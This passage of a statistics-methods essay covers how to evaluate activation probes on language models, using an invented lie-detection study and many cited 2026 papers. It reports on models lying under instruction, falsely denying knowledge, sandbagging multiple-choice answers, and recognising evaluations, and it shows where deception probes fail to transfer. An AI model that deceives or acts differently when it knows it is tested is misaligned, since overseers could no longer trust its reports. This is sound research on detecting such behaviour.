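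The invented team would need eight million fits to repeat its nested cross-validation for 1,000 shuffles. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) avoids most of this work with ridge regression. A ridge probe's prediction for a held-out example is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. A program can therefore compute the weights once and multiply them by each set of shuffled labels. With 1,000 items per class and 2,048 features, computing the weights took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, while refitting the probe for every shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. The penalty must not depend on the labels, since otherwise each shuffle would need its own tuning.

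### Classes that differ on the surface

A permutation test can show that the activations are related to the labels, but not why. If the invented team's lies are longer than its honest replies, a probe that detects length will easily outperform probes trained on shuffled labels.

Braun's study illustrates how hard this is to correct. It tests whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training, using a probe to distinguish these suspect questions from reference questions that the model supposedly never saw. If the probe succeeds, the model may have memorised the suspect questions, or the two sets may be written differently.

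To measure the second possibility, Braun trains a baseline classifier of the same kind, on the same folds, using features that can't reflect the model's memory of the questions:

- the average of the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them;
- the frequencies of short character sequences;
- counts and ratios such as length, share of digits and average word length;
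- how predictable the text is to a second language model that hasn't seen the questions.

On WikiMIA, a public dataset for detecting training data, this baseline reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. WikiMIA separates training texts from other texts by date, so the two classes also differ in topic and vocabulary. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus, the baseline scored about chance (0.49 to 0.52) at separating training texts from held-out ones. A probe's score of 0.85 on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence of memorisation, even if its permutation p-value is very small.

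An obvious next step is to subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's at each layer and keep the largest difference:

T = max over layers of (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy)

For each shuffle of the labels, Braun recomputed both accuracies and kept the maximum again, which corrects for the search over layers. The test still gave false positives in simulations where the two classes differed on the surface but the model had memorised nothing. The false positive rate was 3% when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the activations, 53% when it had 400, and 99% when it had 1,200.

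The extra features made the baseline harder to fit, and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The probe then beat it by picking up the same surface difference more accurately. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the surface features. The probe and the baseline then both score about 0.5, and the difference between them is close to zero. The test therefore detects any relation between labels and text, but Braun wanted to detect one that goes beyond the surface features.

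Braun's solution was to test how accuracy changes with depth, using a weighted sum of the accuracies at all layers, with weights that add up to zero. Subtracting the same baseline from every layer doesn't change this sum, so the size of the baseline no longer matters, and false positives fell to 2.5% or less. But the test relies on surface differences being equally easy to detect at every layer. In a simulation where they became easier to detect with depth, false positives rose to 72%. Braun therefore also subtracts a placebo, which is the same weighted sum for two groups of reference questions that differ on the surface. This lowered the rate to 5%.

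The corrected test still gave too low a p-value on a real model. Other researchers had deliberately trained this model on a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, so surface differences between seen and unseen questions could arise only by chance. One of Braun's four tests gave p = 0.0075. This was odd because that test used questions the model had seen seven times, while neither test on questions seen 50 times was significant. The placebo depended heavily on how Braun split the reference questions. Its standard deviation across splits was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation scores, but the permutation test had treated the placebo as fixed. Including this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about memorisation. Any part of a statistic that researchers estimate from data has to vary in the null distribution too.

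Restricting the shuffle is a simpler way to keep surface differences in the null distribution. *Learning to Read Out* sorts tokens into bins by properties such as frequency, length and capitalisation, and shuffles labels only within each bin. The shuffled labels keep their relation to the binned properties, so a probe trained on the real labels has to use other information to outperform one trained on shuffled labels. The paper also trains a baseline probe on these properties alone.

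The invented team could shuffle labels only among replies of similar length on the same topic. But ten length bands and five topics would make 50 groups, with an average of four transcripts each. Some groups would contain only lies or only honest replies, so shuffling labels within them would change nothing.

Braun recommends another check that works for almost any pipeline. The researcher splits the reference set at random into two halves, treats one as the suspect set, and runs the full analysis. Since nothing distinguishes the halves, repeated runs should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The invented team could do this by labelling a random half of its honest replies as lies.

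### Random features and random directions

Some controls keep the labels and replace the features. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) studies whether BERT, an early language model from Google, represents elements of fiction such as time, space and character. Its control probe uses the real labels of 3,561 training and 1,527 test tokens, but each token's 768 activations are replaced with random numbers of the same overall spread.

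Replacing activations with random numbers breaks the link between features and labels, as shuffling does, but it also removes the structure of the activations. Two uses of the word "yesterday" have similar real activations, so a probe can learn that the word usually refers to time and apply that to the test set. It can't do this with random numbers, because those for one use are unrelated to those for the other. A probe that does much better on real activations than on random numbers may therefore only be recognising words, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to expose.

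Heidari and colleagues used a different control in their study of evaluation awareness. They kept the activations and labels but replaced the probe's direction with a random one, repeating the test with ten seeds. At each layer, they projected the activations from 100 real user chats and 100 benchmark prompts onto the random direction and calculated AUROC. It stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models, while the real probes exceeded 0.7 at their best layers.

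The expected average AUROC of random directions is 0.5 even if every direction separates the classes well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A and both directions are equally likely. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative than the average, because it means that typical directions hardly separated the two kinds of prompt.

Shuffling the labels tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations, and it accounts for any fitting and selection that researchers repeat for each shuffle. Comparing the probe with random directions tests a different null hypothesis, that the probe's direction separates the classes no better than an arbitrary one. Researchers don't fit random directions to the data, so this control can't expose overfitting. It also doesn't correct for choosing the best layer unless researchers choose the best layer for each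 random direction too.

Neither problem explains the result of Heidari and colleagues. Their 16 training pairs were separate from the test prompts, so the probes couldn't overfit the test set. With 100 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest AUROC from 80 such probes on independent layers would average only about 0.60.

They conclude from the control that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but the control can't establish that. User chats and benchmark prompts also differ in format, and a direction that responds to format would beat random directions just as easily. Another reason for caution is that the separation they found in Nemotron3-49B by averaging over tokens had an AUROC of about 0.3, so it ran in the wrong direction. They describe the separation as real but say that its sign depends on the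 benchmark. Researchers who count such a score as a success give themselves two ways to succeed, so they should measure the distance from 0.5 in their null distribution as well.

The comparison with random directions was more informative in another part of the study, where Heidari and colleagues correlated the probe's score for each prompt with a rating of how openly the model's reply mentioned being tested. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B. Random directions reached 0.134 in the same model and did better than the probe in four of the six models. With 1,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.188 would look convincing for a single layer chosen in advance, but this was the highest from all the layers tested.

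### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for the number of places they tested, so a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a similar demonstration with an untrained BERT that had random weights. The network's activations were averaged over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained on these averages could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance in cross-validation.

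They also correlated individual components of the activations with the labels, and many correlations had p-values below 0.05. They expect those correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as the apparent evidence of the salmon's emotions did. Results that clearly beat chance but don't beat an untrained network are harder to interpret.

To test for this, the paper proposes using the permutation test's formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Researchers give the network new random weights B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and count how often a random network scores at least as well as the trained one. The null hypothesis is that training made no difference to the score.

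The paper describes three experiments, in a version with 20 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the names of places. This time the random versions of the model, Pythia-160M, kept their trained input embeddings. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones.

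The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so a layer fails at the 5% level if even one random network matches BERT. BERT's advantage also grew in the later layers, and a test with more networks and sentences might have detected it.

A more basic objection is that random networks still preserve the identity of words. An untrained network gives each token its own fixed vector, and its random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. The average over a sentence therefore depends on its words, and a probe can learn that sentences with "awful" tend to be negative. The probe on untrained BERT has correctly found that the activations contain information about sentiment. A shuffled-label test with enough data should detect this information too, but neither result would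 show that BERT's training produced it.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large this contribution can be. It searches for small sets of activations that signal particular features of the text, then repeats the search on untrained versions of three models. AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, so between a third and a half of the advantage over chance remained without training. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random version of each model, so its results don't show how much the untrained scores would vary.

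What the comparison can show depends on what researchers randomise. If they randomise all the weights, the trained model may score higher only because its input embeddings place similar words close together. If they keep those embeddings, as in the experiment on places, the comparison can show what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this doesn't work for the most common probes. A linear probe with an L2 penalty gives the same predictions after a rotation, because it can rotate its weights to match.

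For the invented study, the team would feed its 200 transcripts to versions of the model with random weights and train the same probes. If these probes reached 66% accuracy, against 70% for the trained model, the team could attribute most of its result to the words in the replies, such as hedges that appear more often in lies. The four-point difference is only eight transcripts, too few to be confident that training added anything.

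## Related examples, few sources and new situations

The invented team's 200 transcripts may provide far less evidence than 200 independent examples would. Suppose the team wrote 20 scenarios and generated ten transcripts from each. If one scenario is about the length of a river, its ten transcripts share a topic, a vocabulary and often whole phrases, so a probe that misclassifies one will probably misclassify several. The binomial standard errors in the earlier sections assume independent examples, so they are too small for data like these.

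### The design effect

Let r be the correlation between the results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) on two transcripts from the same scenario. Each result has variance p(1 − p), as before. The sum of the m results in one scenario has a variance made up of m of these variances and m(m − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p), which comes to m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. For independent results it would be m × p(1 − p). The extra factor is called the design effect:

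design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. With ten transcripts per scenario and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 transcripts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 7.6 percentage points, and the Wilson interval around 70% widens from 63–76% to 54–82%.

The table shows the effective sample size of 200 transcripts for other groupings.

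| Scenarios × transcripts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 × 2 | 182 | 133 | 105 |
| 50 × 4 | 154 | 80 | 54 |
| 20 × 10 | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 4 × 50 | 34 | 8 | 4 |

Generating more transcripts from the same scenarios soon stops helping. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by r, which is 40 for 20 scenarios and r = 0.5.

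The team can roughly estimate r from how much accuracy varies across the 20 scenarios. If the results were independent, the accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. With r = 0.5, it would be 34 points, and the probe would be right almost every time in some scenarios and worse than chance in others.

The mix of labels in a scenario also affects r. Suppose something about the river transcripts makes the probe score all ten as lies. It gets every one right if they are all lies and every one wrong if they are all honest. If five are lies and five are honest, it gets half of them right, and r can be close to zero or even negative.

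### Standard errors for grouped data

Cluster-robust standard errors allow for groups without a separate estimate of r. For each transcript, the team subtracts the overall accuracy from the result to get a deviation. It then adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them:

standard error = √(sum over scenarios of (sum of deviations)²) / n

If the probe gets all ten transcripts in a scenario right, each deviation is 0.3 and their sum is 3, which is squared, so the scenario contributes 9. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, so the same scenario contributes only 0.9. The cluster bootstrap also accounts for the relatedness of transcripts within a scenario. It resamples whole scenarios instead of single transcripts and recomputes the accuracy each time.

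Both methods estimate the differences between scenarios from the scenarios in the sample. With few scenarios, the estimate is unreliable and on average too small. When the groups are equal in size, the usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution. That number is 2.09 for 20 groups, 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two. With only one group, researchers can't estimate how much groups differ.

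### Planning the number of sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied language model benchmarks, where each example is a problem and the score is the share that a model solves. He measured how much less reliable the score is when the problems come from few groups. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which creates problems by filling templates of school maths questions with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small maths model attempt every problem 64 times. He then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems for each of four designs, using 16 attempts per problem, and recorded how much the score varied between sets.

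The table gives the results. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the target score, which is the score on the whole pool of problems.

| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

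The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the real spread more than tripled.

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly related, with a median r of 0.034, compared with about 0.74 for problems from the same maths template. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. The cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the target only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same 40 tasks.

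Qiu mainly asked whether a team could predict this loss of precision before running an evaluation. For the maths benchmark, he estimated r from 15 of the 100 original questions and tested the prediction on templates made from the other 85. He used the design effect to predict that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured ratio was 3.52.

The prediction was too low because the comparison design, with 100 templates, used up a large share of the available ones. Two samples that each contain most of a pool can't differ much, so its scores varied unusually little. Leaving out the noise from repeated attempts and the division into difficulty levels, the corrected formula is:

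variance = (1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t + (1 − v/N) × σ_w²/(tv)

Here the team draws t of the T available sources and v of the N problems in each. σ_b² is the variance between sources and σ_w² is the variance within them. With these corrections, the median predicted ratio over 20 ways of dividing the questions was 3.49, and individual predictions were off by between −13% and +16%.

The corrections apply only if the aim is to estimate the score on the existing pool. The hypothetical team wants to estimate the score on scenarios that nobody has written yet, so T and N are effectively infinite and the formula reduces to the design effect.

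Qiu recommends that teams label the source of every problem, estimate r from earlier results or a pilot, and then choose a design that is precise enough. In his example, a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 maths problems. The predicted standard deviations for the four designs are 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points, so the team needs 50 templates. With only 20 templates, raising the number of problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

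A pilot should include at least 15 sources. With six, the prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20%. After the evaluation, Qiu multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the designs with few sources. However, coverage fell to 76% with ten templates for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

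The maths pilot took 2,560 model calls, while a full evaluation took only 1,600, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the team can reuse its r. However, Qiu did not show that one model's r applies to another. A probing team would also have to allow for r changing with the layer and the type of probe.

### Related examples on both sides of a split

Related examples can also distort the score. If the team assigns transcripts to folds at random, most river transcripts in a test fold will have related transcripts in the training set. A probe can then score well by learning to associate the river with its label.

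*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) shows how much results can depend on how related examples are split. It tests probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct, using ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about the same person. The table compares average AUROC when all questions about a person stay on one side of the train-test split with average AUROC when questions are assigned at random.

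| Model | First method, grouped | First method, random | Second method, grouped | Second method, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Mistral | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |

The second method, a small neural network, gained 0.14 to 0.19 from the random split, while the first gained less than 0.03. The two methods look about equally good with random splits, and the second scores higher on Mistral, but the first is clearly better on all three models when the splits are grouped.

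Leakage can also lower a score. Suppose the invented team's 200 transcripts come from 100 questions, each answered once honestly and once with a lie. With five random folds, the training set would contain the other answer to the same question for about 80% of test transcripts. The two transcripts are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that gives a transcript the label of the most similar training example would get these wrong.

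*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this effect for a probe that detects conflicts between a text and what a model remembers. At layer 8, accuracy was 24% with the pairs split at random and 56% with each pair kept together. The best layer reached about 88%, so choosing a layer by random-split scores could have led the researchers to the wrong one.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both kinds of error in an earlier version of the work, which used probes to predict which of two replies people prefer. One probe was given the difference between two replies' activations as one example and the same difference with its sign reversed as another. It scored 84.5%, but its design guaranteed that it would get both examples right or both wrong. A second probe rated one reply at a time. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply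 in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label, and accuracy fell to 21.75%. The earlier version presented that low score as a finding about the model.

Duplicates may be visible only in the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control probe that had to distinguish two models whose fine-tuning data differed only at random. Its AUROC was suspiciously close to 1 because short or templated replies had identical or nearly identical averaged activations, and ordinary cross-validation had placed these duplicates in both training and test folds. The remedy was to give each cluster of duplicates a group label and keep the whole cluster in one fold.

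Finding leaked examples in a test set doesn't prove that they caused a high score. *PRISM* (2026) checked the released code and data of a published probe, with a reported accuracy of 95.1%, that detects whether a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. In a rebuilt version of the split, 194 of 685 positive test examples appeared word for word in the training set, and 676 of all 1,370 test examples had their paired example there. But a classifier that only counted words scored 96.5% on this split and 96.0% without the leaks. The leaks therefore explain little of the word-counting score, although they could still have inflated the probe's. The larger problem is that counting words such as "test" and "hypothetical" was enough to match the probe's accuracy.

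A grouped split prevents leakage by assigning whole groups to folds. The invented team would put four of its 20 scenarios in each fold and check that no scenario appears in both the training and test sets. Any inner folds used to choose a layer or penalty need the same grouping. The confidence interval must also account for the groups, because the data still come from only 20 scenarios. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits its data by question and resamples whole questions to compute its intervals.

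The right way to group examples can be hard to identify. Qiu first divided the maths templates within each difficulty level, so that no template was in both the pilot and the test data. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and 28 to 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 questions also appeared in the test data. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged, but the estimate of r for the score based on 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28, perhaps partly because the new pilot had fewer questions.

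Hai and Li compared grouped and random cross-validation on identical data and found almost no difference. Their sentences come from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, and each context appears with both values of a demographic attribute. Grouped cross-validation keeps all sentences from one context in the same fold. For two GPT-2 models and four attributes, random folds raised AUROC by at most 0.011 when 30% of sentences mentioned a demographic group, and by less than 0.0001 when all of them did.

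They attribute the small gap to this design, in which the label cannot be predicted from the context alone. Data collected from ordinary text may lack this property, so they still recommend grouped folds by default. They also suggest running both versions, because the gap between the results measures leakage with little extra work.

Random folds are appropriate if the probe will only be used on new transcripts from the same 20 scenarios. Grouped folds estimate how well it would do on new scenarios of the same general type, and most claims about lying require at least that estimate.

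### A lie detector on new kinds of lie

A probe that works on new scenarios may still fail on a new kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested both cases in their study of how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs. They trained lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset.

In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive about the statement that Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama replied that it was false and that Bishkek was a traditional dish. Such a reply counts as a lie only if the model gave the correct answer under at least four neutral prompts. Each model has 5,010 to 5,432 transcripts based on 434 to 468 statements, most of which have 6 to 12 transcripts each.

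For each run, Goyal and colleagues put 70% of the statements in the training pool and 30% in the test set, keeping all transcripts of a statement together. They drew 100 to 3,000 transcripts from the pool and trained small neural networks (probes) on them. The most limited probe received only the words of the question and reply. Others also received a summary of the probabilities the language model had assigned to each word, and some of these also received the activations of up to six layers, starting near the output.

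The table gives AUROC on new statements, averaged over the four models, for the largest probes.

| Training transcripts | Text only | With word probabilities | With one hidden layer | With six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A probe trained on activations from one hidden layer, using 100 transcripts, did better than a text-only probe trained on 3,000. However, the researchers computed the activations with the system prompt in place, while the text-only probe's input left it out. The activations may therefore have helped partly because they contain traces of the prompt's instruction to deceive.

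The curves flatten towards the bottom of the table, but this doesn't show that 3,000 examples are enough. If each statement has about 12 transcripts, a random draw of 1,000 already includes about 98% of the statements in the training pool, so the next 2,000 transcripts are nearly all more replies about the same statements. Goyal and colleagues also attribute the flattening to the limited variety of the data.

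They ran every combination of data, access and probe size 64 times, using eight random draws of the data and eight training seeds for each draw. Their contour plots show the highest test-set score from the 64 runs, and selecting the best run this way inflates the scores. For Mistral with text only, 560 transcripts and a probe of 2,000 parameters, the best run scored 0.760 and the average was 0.712. The table above and the study's line plots use averages.

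The 95% intervals in the line plots are calculated from the eight data draws. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made them about half as wide. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because all eight draws come from the same statements and have overlapping test sets. Nadeau and Bengio's correction would roughly double the width of the intervals at the largest training size.

Goyal and colleagues then applied the trained probes, without retraining, to three other kinds of lie:

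- A user states a harmful aim and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question, and the model falsely denies it.
- A user with a harmful aim asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different option from its usual one.
- The model describes its own character as the opposite of what it normally claims.

The drop in average AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 described earlier, for probes with all the data and full access, averages over results that vary widely. For Llama, AUROC fell by 0.18 on lies about character and by 0.49, to chance, on the multiple-choice lies. The lies about character resemble the training data most closely, since their system prompts can also tell the model to lie. The multiple-choice replies are a single letter, while the training replies are one or two sentences, so the change in format may explain part of the drop.

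Adding training data often made transfer worse. With six hidden layers, average AUROC on the new lies was 0.695 with 100 transcripts, peaked at 0.701 with 300 and fell to 0.668 with 3,000. Over the same range, performance on the original kind of lie kept improving. This is likely because the extra transcripts fitted the probe more closely to features of instructed lies.

Averaged over the hidden layers, transfer fell with more data in seven of the 11 combinations of model and test set and rose in the other four. There were 11 combinations because one of the test sets was a subset of the first kind of lie. The changes ranged from −0.157 for Mistral on multiple-choice lies to +0.072 for Gemma on lies about character. Without hidden layers, more data improved transfer on average.

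### When probes do transfer

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found much better transfer across writing styles. He trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to separate honest from deceptive replies to factual questions, then asked the models to reply in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the original probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, about chance.

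Kumar next added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. Average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest one. He concludes that the earlier failure came from narrow training data.

Most of the apparent recovery from 0.485 comes from a change of layer rather than from the added styles. The second experiment used a different layer of the largest model, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the four unseen ones. Adding the styles raised this by 0.06.

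The probes may also transfer well because they detect something other than deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these examples just as well as they scored the successful lies. Kumar therefore thinks they may detect the deceptive prompt, which stays the same across styles.

In the same study, probes transferred poorly between different kinds of deception. With the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions scored 0.46 on role-play deception and 0.147, far below chance, on replies that contradicted the model's beliefs. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new data did not improve transfer on average.

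### The number of kinds

A confidence interval computed from one dataset doesn't account for differences between datasets, which can be much larger than the sampling error. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model wrote five prompts for generating training data for each of six tasks. With 590 examples per prompt, redrawing the examples changed AUROC by a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.016. The gap between the best and worst prompt was 0.01 on one task and 0.23 on another. Some prompts deliberately departed from the original task, so this range may be wider than usual. Data from only one prompt would not have shown whether the gap on a given task was small or large.

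For a claim about lying in general, each kind of lie is effectively one example. Suppose a hypothetical probe has exact AUROCs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on three new kinds of lie. The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation between kinds is 0.15. With only three kinds, the t distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of 0.67 ± 0.38, which runs from 0.29 to beyond the maximum of 1. More transcripts of these three kinds would not narrow the interval.

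Consistent success on a few kinds of example is also weak evidence. If a probe works on all four of four randomly chosen styles, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of styles where it fails. Even this bound is hard to defend, because researchers rarely choose styles or kinds of lie at random.

Leaving out one source at a time makes good use of a small number of sources. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict the language level of student essays from nine collections in seven languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement with the human ratings was 0.587 for held-out essays from the same mix of collections as the training essays, and 0.379 for essays from a collection left out of training.

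A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length also did worse on unseen collections. The probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the activations had added did not carry over. Language, topic and rating method all differ between the collections, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the drop.

The invented team has only one kind of lie, false answers to factual questions under instruction, so it can't run such a test. If it divided its 200 labels equally among five kinds, it could train on four and test on the fifth, in rotation. Each test would then have only 40 transcripts and a margin of error of about 14 points, before allowing for related examples. That is too imprecise to rank the five kinds, but precise enough to detect a fall from 95% accuracy to chance, which no larger sample of the original kind could detect.

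## When a weak result or a small difference means anything

Suppose the invented team's probes had classified only 103 of the 200 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 51.5%. The model might not represent lying, or its activations could carry the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The team might also have too few transcripts to fit a good probe or to tell its score from luck.

A linear probe can miss a signal, as in the square described earlier, with lies at two opposite corners and honest replies at the other two. On such data, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however many examples it gets. A probe with a curved boundary could separate the classes, but flexible probes usually need more data. Hai and Li tried two flexible probes, a support vector machine and a small neural network, on 72 combinations of language model, demographic attribute and share of sentences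 that mention a group, with 300 sentences each. Compared with the linear probe, the median change in AUROC was −0.068 for the support vector machine and −0.015 for the neural network. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 of the 72 cases, the support vector machine in 46 and the neural network in 53. With a few hundred examples, a nonlinear probe's failure to detect a signal may be even weaker evidence that there is none than a linear probe's failure.

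### How strong a signal has to be

The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold for AUROC is z₁ = 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. To pass that threshold in 80% of studies, the probe's true AUROC has to be another z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations higher. This gives Hai and Li's detection condition:

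true AUROC − 0.5 ≥ (z₁ + z₂) × σ₀

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of AUROC at chance, which is about 1/√(3n) for n test examples in two equal classes. With 200 transcripts, the true AUROC has to be at least 0.60, or an accuracy of about 57% if each class's scores follow a bell curve. With a single fold of 40, it has to be at least 0.73, or an accuracy of about 67%. For a cross-validated score, Hai and Li's multiplier of 1.4 raises the requirement for 200 transcripts from 0.60 to 0.64.

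These thresholds apply to the probe's score, and a poorly fitted probe can score low even when the signal is strong. Under the formula given earlier, a difference-of-means probe trained on 160 transcripts with 4,096 independent features would reach an AUROC of 0.60 only if an ideal probe could classify 83% of transcripts correctly. If the activations varied in only 50 directions, the ideal probe's accuracy would need to be only 64%. A score near chance could therefore be consistent with a fairly strong signal or almost rule one out, depending on how many directions the activations vary in.

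### Labels that show in only some texts

A signal can be strong where it occurs and still be hard to detect because most texts don't contain it. In Hai and Li's experiments, a fraction α of the sentences mention a demographic group, and the rest have random labels. Let s be the separation between the two classes among the sentences that do mention a group, in standard deviations. Each pair of a positive and a negative sentence falls into one of three cases:

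- Both sentences mention a group, with probability α². The best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations.
- Only one does, with probability 2α(1 − α). The separation is then half as large, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither does, with probability (1 − α)². The ranking is a coin flip.

The best possible AUROC is the average over the three cases:

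α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1, and the excess over 0.5 is about α(2 − α)/2. This gives the earlier ceiling of 0.755 for α = 0.3, and a ceiling of 0.549 for α = 0.05. If an auditor tests 100 such sentences and gets an AUROC of 0.55, the result is within one standard deviation of chance, but a model that encodes the attribute perfectly would produce the same result.

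To find the number of test examples needed, an auditor can put this excess into the detection condition. Hai and Li also give a shortcut:

n = (2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(sα))²

The shortcut approximates the excess as αs/(2√π), which is accurate only for small s. Hai and Li measured separations from 8.3 to 39.8 with real language models and sentences made from templates. At the upper end, with α = 0.1, the shortcut gives an excess of 1.12 and so an AUROC of 1.62, above the maximum of 1.

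The table compares the two calculations for α = 0.1, a one-sided 5% level and 80% power.

| Separation s | Where it occurs | Best possible AUROC | Examples needed, full condition | Examples needed, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hypothetical weak signal | 0.527 | 2,730 | 2,600 |
| 2.8 | Lowest value on paraphrased sentences | 0.566 | 480 | 330 |
| 8.3 | Lowest value on template sentences | 0.595 | 230 | 38 |
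| 39.8 | Highest value on template sentences | 0.595 | 230 | 2 |

An auditor who followed the shortcut at s = 8.3 would collect 38 sentences, and about four of them would mention a group. The study's power would be about 26% instead of 80%.

The error has little effect on Hai and Li's results. When they compare theory with experiment, they note that the boundary no longer depends on s above about 6, and they use the full condition in the sample-size formula they recommend to practitioners. But in their abstract and introduction, they present the shortcut as the general threshold. They also use it to argue that a small error in s would barely move the threshold. That conclusion holds for their template sentences, but the reason is that s hardly matters at such large separations.

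Even the full condition understates the data needed, because it assumes the best possible probe. On artificial data, Hai and Li's fitted probes detected the signal half the time only when α was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted value. Since the required n is roughly proportional to 1/α², compensating with more data would take about four to six times as many examples.

In ordinary text, α is also hard to measure. Hai and Li applied a gender probe trained on sentences that mention a man or a woman to sentences that mention only a profession. The probe separated male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. If the true labels follow such stereotypes, counting only the sentences that explicitly mention a man or a woman would underestimate how many carry a signal.

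### Positive controls

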